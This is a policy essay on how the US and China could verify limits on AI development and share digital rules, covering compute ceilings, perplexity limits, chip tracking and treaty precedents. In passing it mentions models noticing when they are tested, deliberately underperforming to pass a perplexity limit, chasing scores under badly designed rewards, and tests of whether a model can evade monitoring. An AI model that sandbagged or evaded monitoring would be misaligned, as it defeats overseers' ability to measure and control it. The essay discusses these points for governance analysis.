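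Rewards worked better when they arrived in stages. The ozone fund paid China over several years as it closed factories that made ozone-depleting chemicals, so both sides had a reason to continue. American tariffs and threats seem to have become much less effective at restraining Chinese hacking once the trade war was under way. Washington could offer staged rewards by easing chip controls as China met each step of an agreement.

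In the United States, a law passed by Congress would give companies a duty that did not depend only on the president's word. In China, a published rule with a named agency responsible for it would at least make a reversal visible. Either government could still leave the agreement, so the terms of exit also matter. Six months' notice was enough for missile defences that would take years to build. But some estimates put the entire American lead in AI at about six months, so limits on AI would have to stay in force well after a country announced that it was leaving.

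## Can compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

The United States and China could check each other's compliance with some limits on AI today, but only by showing foreign inspectors much of what their AI companies keep secret. Researchers are working on methods that would reveal less, but most need years of further development. Some limits are also much easier to check than others, depending on what they measure.

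### What a ceiling could measure

Training compute is the easiest candidate. It takes chips, buildings and electricity, all of which outsiders can look for.

A compute ceiling goes out of date as training methods improve. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which is between the two estimates that MIRI has used. Frontier models also need less compute than many people assume. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A ceiling at 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, would have stopped few of them.

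A ceiling on tested capabilities would track the danger more closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three things a foreign tester would need: proof that the model under test is the one the developer really uses, protection for both sides' secrets, and tests that work. Better hardware could help with the first two. The third is a scientific problem, and it may be getting harder, since OpenAI expects more capable models to be better at noticing when someone is testing them.

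Governments could instead limit the share of AI research done by AI, which is what people worried about recursive self-improvement care about most, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. A company where AI chooses the experiments is probably closer to self-improvement than one where AI writes nearly all the code but people choose every experiment. Yet if people write more of the code at the first company, a count of AI-written lines would rank it lower. Inspectors could use the compute that a company uses to run its own research agents as a rough substitute, but only the company's internal records would show it.

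### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and proposes basing them on perplexity and other tests.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The more probability it gives to the tokens that really do come next, the lower its perplexity. Developers usually report the logarithm, which they also call the loss:

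log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct one.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for the company's models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is normal, this means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91 (40%). A model that scored about 0.76 (47%) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (about 50%), but does not know what they will be.

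He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI has not proposed a number for the limit or a body to enforce it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it covers only the first stage of training, on text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers, can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

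| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, thezvi says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved a great deal.

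Kaplan also thinks a limit on perplexity alone would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based in the companies. This combination would be harder to evade than a limit on a single number, but a foreign inspector would have to see much more.

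A limit on perplexity would reflect improvements in training methods that a compute ceiling misses. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think even a simple limit would be worth having, but they see two large problems. A company could make a capable model score badly on purpose, so auditors would have to read the model's training code and data. Companies would also keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force, and anyone who broke or left the agreement could use them all at once.

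OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code, which it would be unlikely to share with a Chinese laboratory for comparison. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of test text. The text would have to stay secret, because a developer that knew it could train its model to do badly on it. The developer would also want to keep its model secret, so the test would have to run on a computer that both sides trusted.

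### Counting the chips

Any limit on AI training requires some idea of how many advanced chips each country has. Choussat and Khoja would start with the few companies that make them:

1. Chip makers hand over their production and sales records.
2. Each country declares its data centres and the chips in them.
3. Inspectors compare the two lists, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for sites that nobody declared.

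Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors would have to visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They think these inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would track chips rather than search for secret buildings, partly because several small data centres may soon be able to train one model together.

A small error in the chip count can matter a lot. Suppose chipmakers' records show a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and inspectors can account for all but 1%. At the speed MIRI assumes in its draft treaty, the missing 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run, in 28 hours. They would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶. A low limit therefore requires a nearly perfect count, and raising it to leave more room for error would also allow more capable models.

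The count of chips would start from poor records, because American export controls have pushed part of the trade into smuggling. To give an honest total, China would have to declare chips that its companies bought in breach of American law. It would probably do so only if Washington promised not to confiscate them or punish the buyers.

Future chips could report their location. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show the chip's maximum distance from that server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against this.

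### Checking what the chips do

A chip's location does not show whether the chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, but they cannot show what it is computing.

Electricity use gives some clues about what AI chips are doing, since training a model and running it draw power in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubted that this would work well against a government determined to disguise its activity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has since tested the idea directly, measuring the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, ran them and did unrelated work. Some trials hid training inside work declared as serving users. That is the right kind of test, but a data centre may have tens of thousands of chips and an owner with years to prepare.

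A more thorough method resembles a financial audit. The data centre logs every job, and inspectors check enough of the log to show that the unexplained computing time is too little for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 of them, or just under 4%, so the operator would have to account for more than 96% of the month's chip-hours to rule one out. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the data centre could not break it in a single month even if it used every chip.

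Inspectors would need to re-run only a random sample of the jobs in the log. If 4% of the entries were false, re-running 100 jobs would give inspectors about a 98% chance of finding at least one false entry. Finding somewhere to re-run the jobs is difficult because they contain the company's code and data. Both governments would have to trust the same data centre not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

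Other methods try to avoid reading the code at all:

- **Slower connections.** Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are tiny. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups could serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together.
- **A guard processor.** A second, tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the job that the owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips.
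- **Fingerprints of traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to monitor the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of trusting each chip. Equipment on the link would record a short code derived from the data, which inspectors could later compare with the declared work.

Engineers are now building some of this. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by Amodo, describes a pilot that combines traffic monitoring with re-running jobs on one rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes failures as well as successes. Both firms benefit from describing the field as promising, but a sceptical government would most want to see the published failures.

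Most of this research covers only part of the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of the methods, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. It also leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may well be harder to overcome than the engineering problems.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja think governments could use human inspectors instead of most of the new technology. In their proposal, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything.

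Inspectors might begin each day with the jobs that used the most compute, ask what each was for, and compare the answer with the code and the team's messages. AI agents could search the rest of the records for anything suspicious. These inspections would allow much more specific rules than counting chips does. Inspectors could check how long AI agents worked without supervision, or whether a company was training a model in a forbidden skill. Inspection of this kind is also the only method here that could reveal much about the share of research done by AI.

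Chinese inspectors might learn how American companies build their models, but Choussat and Khoja argue that inspection would add little to what a determined government can already steal. They say these secrets already leak because employees change jobs and researchers publish, and that foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks.

This answer is only partly convincing. A spy gets fragments and may not know which ones matter, while an inspector could see the whole process and ask an engineer to explain it. The country that is ahead would also give away more than it learned. American officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying American models are unlikely to accept that in exchange for a slowdown.

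Choussat and Khoja also point to the Russian and American inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Covers hid the warheads' design from the inspectors, but in an AI company, the code that shows whether a training run is legal may also be the secret.

The American companies that signed the White House accord have set 31 December as the date for hiring the outside auditor it calls for, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. China would have no reason to rely on auditors whom American companies choose and pay. But the auditors' work, like that of the embedded evaluators Amodei wants, could show how much an inspector needs to see.

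### Access that reassures also exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary of their argument, a government will accept a limit only if it can see enough to know that its rival is complying. But the same access may reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the government could exploit in a later crisis or war. Sometimes one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, and then they cannot agree even if both want the limit.

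Checking compliance without exposing secrets is hardest where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions, and by how closely the two are mixed. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites can count them. Military biotechnology is hard to tell from civilian biotechnology and closely mixed with it, so weapons inspectors have to enter working factories full of unrelated commercial secrets.

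A large AI data centre is almost as visible as a missile field, but its chips may serve chatbot users and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking a training run could also learn how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency, where the bottlenecks were, and which buildings were used for military work.

Governments could keep military AI work in separate data centres with too few chips for a large training run. Inspectors might then only need to count the chips at those sites, and could concentrate on the commercial ones. Each side would have to trust that count, which is much easier to check than software.

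### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute over inspections of suspected nuclear tests shows how such a negotiation can fail. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven, down from about 20 earlier. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, so agreeing on a number might not have been enough.

Inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors to tell explosions from earthquakes. Suppose instruments recorded 20 suspicious tremors in a year and five were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 60% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 92% chance. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would fall to 15% and 35%.

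These invented figures show how much the extra visits would help, but whether 60% is enough depends on how much harm one secret test would do, how a cheater would react to the risk of exposure, and how much spying each visit would allow. Daley stresses that each government's number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

Opponents of a deal can exploit that doubt. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes a long argument about muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Critics of a test ban assumed it would be easy and said any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters answered that the cavity would be hard to build and that a country caught cheating would face serious consequences.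 Scientific research could narrow the disagreement, but it could not determine how much risk of cheating was acceptable.

Governments would have similar arguments over a compute ceiling. They would have to decide how large a secret training run the verification system must be able to catch, how reliably, and how soon. Speed matters more than it did for nuclear tests, because a country that discovers a forbidden model after its rival has trained and copied it can no longer stop the rival from having it.

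### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

People usually assume that better monitoring makes a treaty easier to reach. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give an example from the end of the Cold War, when new ways to verify missiles gave negotiators more options and eventually made the INF Treaty possible.

Daley thinks a monitoring system that is better at spotting a forbidden training run may also be better at spying. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A government must also consider what its rival could learn from the same data in ten years, with better AI to analyse it.

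Suppose American officials need to see 30% of a Chinese data centre's records to feel confident that China is complying, and Beijing will show up to 40%, so a deal is possible. Then a new analysis tool lets the Americans reach the same confidence with 20%. But the tool also extracts more secrets from each record, so Beijing will now show only 15%, and a deal is no longer possible. Daley describes how this can escalate. When Beijing shows less, critics in Washington point to the added uncertainty and demand more access, which makes Beijing more worried about spying.

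The argument is strongest for systems that collect raw data for the inspector to interpret, and weaker for a device that reports only whether a data centre has kept to the limit. Daley wants monitoring to work this way, with the inspected country able to check what each device has recorded and passed on. Nobody has shown that such a device can stop a determined government from extracting more information. Even if it can, the inspectors' own spy agencies could combine its reports with satellite images, job advertisements and other sources.

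He also wants experts from both countries to test equipment together before their governments commit to positions. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing methods that later went into the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, is a modest start. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check, and how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust.

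### What could be checked, and when

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed whether governments could verify several kinds of agreement, both at that time and after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed that verification would be hard: small data centres could train large models together, algorithms would improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work that an agreement might also have to cover.

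| Type of agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

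The fourth row seems to contradict Choussat and Khoja, who think governments could check a slowdown now. The difference is mostly over how much secrecy to preserve. Harack and colleagues look for methods that even security-sensitive institutions could accept, while Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors see nearly everything inside the companies. Scher and Thiergart fall in between. They think most of the technical methods need years of work, but that physical access can often replace them.

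Shutting down data centres is the limit that governments could check most easily today, but it is also the most drastic. David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a pause now would probably mean doing this. Inspectors can see that a building is using almost no power and that its chips are still there, without reading any code. Few governments would accept such a shutdown before a disaster, since hospitals and businesses would lose the AI services they rely on. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

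Governments could also start counting chips and declaring large data centres now. Both sides could set a high limit on training compute at the declared sites if they accepted inspectors there, though a secret site could still go unnoticed. Advance notice of large training runs would need the same checks, but mistakes would matter less because neither side would have promised to stop them.

Both a low compute ceiling that protected company secrets and foreign tests of a model's perplexity or capabilities would have to wait for equipment that engineers have so far tried only on a small scale. The five-year estimate for this equipment assumes a more serious effort than the few pilot projects so far. Even if governments had started that effort in July 2025, the estimate would put completion in 2030, much later than many AI developers expect the danger to arrive.

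Nobody has a convincing way to verify some limits, such as the ban in MIRI's draft on research into better algorithms. The same is true of the understanding Bessent described, that people must take part in military decisions. A drone that waits for a soldier's approval can look identical to one that does not, and neither army is likely to let the other read its software.

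## Can states with different values share limits on digital technology?

States with very different values have agreed on digital rules, usually when each government could apply the rules for its own reasons and interpret them itself. In 2021 China and most of the world's democracies adopted a UNESCO text against mass surveillance by AI, but none is known to have closed a surveillance programme because of it. China, Russia, Britain and Germany have since signed a binding treaty on cybercrime, which is not yet in force. Nearly all of these rules cover how people use digital technology, and none caps how capable an AI system may become.

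### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and four co-authors based in Britain and China argued that governments could make progress on AI ethics without agreeing about philosophy or resolving decades of political tension, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. They said countries would not all have to follow the same standards. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) reports that they thought misunderstanding and mistrust between cultures were often bigger obstacles to cooperation than fundamental differences. The guide recommends publishing documents in several languages and exchanging researchers.

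The idea that people can agree on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them is much older than AI. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights in the 1940s on condition that nobody asked them why. Similarly, a religious government might ban fake nude images because it considers nudity immoral, while a liberal one might ban them because the person pictured has not consented. The two governments would treat almost every case alike, except those in which the person has consented.

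In *Lost in Translation* (2026), an interview study, many interviewees said that AI ethics frameworks fail abroad because words such as "harm" and "fairness" reflect one culture's assumptions. If so, two governments could adopt the same wording and keep doing opposite things.

### The UNESCO text on surveillance

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. Paragraph 26 includes the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." China accepted it. The United States, then outside UNESCO, attended the negotiations as an observer, while 102 member states took part, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The United States rejoined in 2023, but the Trump administration has given notice that the country will leave again at the end of 2026.

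The sentence was easy to accept because states apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis" and the text doesn't define either key term. UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos did not name any country or company as the ban's target when she explained it to reporters, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Another paragraph confirms that states can regulate data generated in or passing through their territory. That suits China's insistence on controlling its own internet, though European privacy law depends on much the same claim.

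AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, welcomed the UNESCO recommendation's language on surveillance and said it was sorely missing from the EU's draft AI law (AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*). European governments were thus more willing to condemn mass surveillance in a nonbinding text than in a binding law.

Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some of the states adopting the text were known to use AI for such surveillance. China was an obvious case. In 2019 Human Rights Watch had examined a police app used in Xinjiang, where many Uyghurs live, and found that it flagged people for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. China's police kept using such methods after 2021. They used cameras and phone data to find people who had joined the November 2022 protests against COVID-19 controls.

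Democracies have also kept using facial recognition cameras. London's police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and compared them with a watchlist. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that in effect banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. British officials would say that a watchlist makes their scanning targeted, and Chinese officials would say that theirs prevents crime, so both governments can deny practising mass surveillance.

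The political systems differ more in what people can do about surveillance. Ed Bridges, a campaigner in Cardiff, sued the police over live facial recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that they had used it unlawfully. A Uyghur in Xinjiang had no realistic way to bring such a case. But Bridges relied on British law, and could not have won his case with a UNESCO recommendation.

### What China's social credit system is

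China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists, compliance records and local schemes. Much of it concerns companies, and officials run most of it with ordinary databases, not AI. China has no national score for each citizen, although many people in the West assume that "social scoring" describes one.

The part that affects individuals most is a court blacklist of people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford to pay. In late 2023 it held more than 8 million names. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on most high-speed trains.

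A commercial service and some local trials also helped create the myth of the single score. Sesame Credit, run by an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba, gives a score to people who choose to join. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, tried giving residents points for good behaviour. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities to penalise people only where the law allowed it.

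The system can still do harm. Liu Hu, a journalist who had accused officials of corruption, found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had blacklisted him after he lost a defamation case.

China could therefore adopt UNESCO's sentence on social scoring without shutting anything down. Part of the Western alarm was about a system that did not exist, which supports ÓhÉigeartaigh's point about misunderstanding. Better translation would help less with the dispute over police surveillance, because Chinese leaders openly treat preventing unrest as a proper use of technology, and many people in democracies understand that and object to it.

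### European bans and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that applies to companies as well as public bodies. Its Article 5 has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025) lists the eight original bans:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
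- exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile;
- collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases;
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
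- live facial recognition by police in public places.

Several of these bans have exceptions. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. Under Article 5, they may also use it to find suspects in crimes on a fixed list, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. Banks can still score borrowers. The act does not cover military or national security uses, so it does not restrain European intelligence services.

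EU lawmakers added two more bans in July 2026, which took effect on 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. They cover AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to tools made to produce this material, and to general tools that can foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. But lawmakers wrote in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the bans should not stop companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to make images, so a company may build a very powerful image model as long as it controls what it sells.

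China has written separate rules for each kind of technology, mostly through the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator. The newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover companion chatbots, which talk to users like a friend or partner. The regulator and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April, citing risks such as emotional dependency, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Users must be able to leave a conversation easily, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

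On paper, Chinese and European rules often resemble each other.

| Subject | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended content | The largest platforms must offer a feed that is not based on profiling | Since March 2022, users can turn off personal recommendations |
| AI-made content | Hidden marks in the file, and disclosure of deepfakes | Since September 2025, visible labels and hidden marks |
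| Facial recognition | Police may not use it live in public, with exceptions | Since June 2025, a business may not make a face scan the only option if another method would work |
| Manipulation | No manipulative systems that cause significant harm | No algorithms that induce addiction; companion chatbots must be easy to leave |

European and Chinese rules differ more in purpose than in wording. Europeans want labels so that people can tell what is real. Chinese regulators want that too, but labels also help them trace a rumour to the person who started it. China's rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to promote "positive energy", a party term for uplifting content that supports the official line. Since 2023, chatbots open to the public in China must also uphold "core socialist values".

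On facial recognition, the EU's ban mainly restrains the police, while China's rules mainly restrain businesses. In 2020 a Chinese court ordered a safari park in Hangzhou to delete the facial data of Guo Bing, a law professor who had sued. The Chinese rules still let the authorities put recognition cameras in public places for public security. This exception covers most of what UNESCO's sentence seemed to forbid.

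China and the democracies come closest to each other in how they regulate companion chatbots. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires these chatbots to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. A Chinese draft of December 2025 proposed a reminder after two hours. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the draft as a move beyond censorship to address the wider social harms of AI. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes China as the latest of several jurisdictions to act.

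Even here, a common text would be hard to agree on. The Chinese draft told companies to assess users' emotions and intervene if users seemed desperate or addicted. A voice chatbot that did this in a European school could break the ban on emotion recognition, unless it qualified for the medical or safety exception. Californian and Chinese officials both want to protect lonely teenagers, and each can write a good rule separately, but they disagree about how closely a company should watch those teenagers.

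### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime shows that states with rival political systems can agree on a binding digital treaty. Russia proposed it, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start drafting it. The United States and the EU opposed this because they preferred the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. The Budapest Convention had 82 parties by June 2026 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026), but neither Russia nor China has joined it.

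Western governments joined the UN negotiations anyway, which ran from 2022 to 2024 (Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*), and both sides made concessions. Russia's 2021 draft included crimes such as extremism and incitement to subversive activities. The final list is much narrower. It includes breaking into computers, online child abuse and laundering the proceeds of cybercrime, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*.

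In return, governments that wanted a broad treaty got help with electronic evidence for any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They also got further talks on a protocol that would add offences. Western governments obtained clauses on human rights, including one against using the treaty to suppress free expression. In August 2024, Iran called a vote to delete that clause and lost by 102 to 23. That December, the General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote.

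Rights groups object most to the rule on serious crimes, because each country defines such crimes in its own law. In Thailand, for example, insulting the monarchy carries up to 15 years in prison. If the treaty were in force for both Thailand and Britain, Thai police could ask British police for data from a critic's email account. Britain could refuse if it believed Thailand was punishing the person for political opinions. But a government that sympathised with Thailand's law could hand over the data.

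The AI Act also uses a four-year threshold in its exception for police facial recognition, but combines it with a fixed list of crimes that all EU countries share. The UN negotiators probably could not have agreed on such a list. They let each government decide which crimes count as serious, much as UNESCO's members did with "mass surveillance". Unlike UNESCO's text, the UN treaty gives police in one country a legal way to obtain evidence from another.

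By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN cybercrime convention, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts two-thirds of the EU's members among them. The signatories range from Australia and France to Iran and North Korea. India, Norway and the Netherlands signed in September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States has not signed. Its State Department told The Record in October 2025 that it was still reviewing the treaty.

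States have been much slower to ratify the treaty than to sign it. After the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime expected the treaty to reach the required 40 ratifications fairly soon. More than a year later, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it.

All three have refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Qatar has also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they contradict Islamic law and its social values. Qatar probably does not want to permit these things. Several Muslim-majority countries had complained during the negotiations that the articles left room for lawful exceptions. The governments agree that these things are wrong but disagree about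 why.

### The dispute over new offences

The narrow list of crimes may grow. UN members will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating the protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants it to cover people who deliberately spread false information using AI. China also wants it to make payment and advertising companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft goes further and includes extremism, public disorder and offences about historical content.

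The EU, Britain and Norway have urged restraint in adding crimes to the convention. Britain wants proof that neither the convention nor any other international agreement already covers the conduct before anyone adds a crime. Using AI to commit an old crime, such as using a cloned voice for fraud, does not by itself make it a new crime.

Shared practice does not extend to China's proposal on false information. Britain and China could cooperate against a gang that uses AI to impersonate bank staff, since both can recognise the victim's loss. But a crime of spreading falsehoods needs somebody to decide what is false, and in China that would be a court answerable to the party. Opponents of the proposal have time, because the treaty's members cannot consider adopting a protocol until at least 60 countries have joined.

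Governments are also deadlocked over how far independent groups may take part in the treaty's meetings. In January 2026 they failed to agree on how long such groups could keep their accreditation, when they could speak, and whether they could mention the situation in a particular country. The last point matters because rights groups cannot report a specific abuse without naming the country involved. Mexico offered a compromise, and talks continue on that basis.

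### A treaty among like-minded states

The Council of Europe's convention on AI suggests that having similar values does not ensure that governments can agree on stricter rules, so different values may not be the main obstacle. The convention, whose full title refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States, but not China.

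The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires little of its members. Each country may choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies or take other measures, according to the European Commission (2025). The United States had pressed for that choice in the negotiations. Activities that protect national security are exempt, and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a blanket exemption. Members must report on what they have done, but lawyers at Bird & Bird found no strict criteria for enforcement, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*.

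Two years after the convention opened for signature, 21 parties had signed it but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

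Democracies that agreed on the value of privacy still wanted to protect their technology companies and spy agencies. Similar values may make it easier to draft a treaty's preamble, but they do not make governments more willing to restrain themselves.

### Limits on children's use

Governments with different political systems sometimes adopt similar limits without negotiating. In 2011, democratic South Korea banned children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. It announced the end of that ban in 2021, in the same week that China tightened its own rules to limit children to three hours of online games a week. Since December 2024, Vietnam, a one-party state like China, has told companies to limit minors to three hours of games a day.

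Australia went further than China in one respect by requiring major social media platforms, from December 2025, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms that fail to comply can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The companies had removed about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. In November 2025, Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for similar age limits.

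China and Australia enforce their limits in ways that reflect their different political systems. Chinese game companies check players against a national identity database. Australia's parliament, worried about privacy, barred platforms from accepting only government identity documents as proof of age. Australia penalises only the companies, not children or parents.

As with gene editing, a country can keep its own limit whatever others do, so each government can choose an age and a method that its public will accept. But a country that adopted a limit on its own can also drop it without breaking an agreement, as South Korea did when it let teenagers play games at night again.

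### Applying this to a limit on AI

ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument applies better to a limit on computing power than to a ban on surveillance. Each government can define "mass surveillance" for itself, but a limit of 10²⁴ operations means the same thing in China and the United States. Inspectors could enforce that limit without the two sides agreeing on why they want it, as with the 14-day limit on embryo research.

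The two governments' reasons for accepting the limit would matter again when they decided whether to raise it. If researchers found a reliable way to make models obey their owners, a government that had feared losing control of AI might want to raise the limit. A government that had feared its rival's army would have more reason to keep it, because the rival could now reliably control its powerful models.

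National security would be harder to address. The EU's AI law and the Council of Europe's AI convention both exempt it, and a ceiling on AI with the same exemption would not cover the secret military projects that each side fears. Democracies have not been willing to put their intelligence services under common AI rules, even with their allies. To cover those projects, the United States and China would have to accept more constraints from each other than European governments have accepted among themselves.

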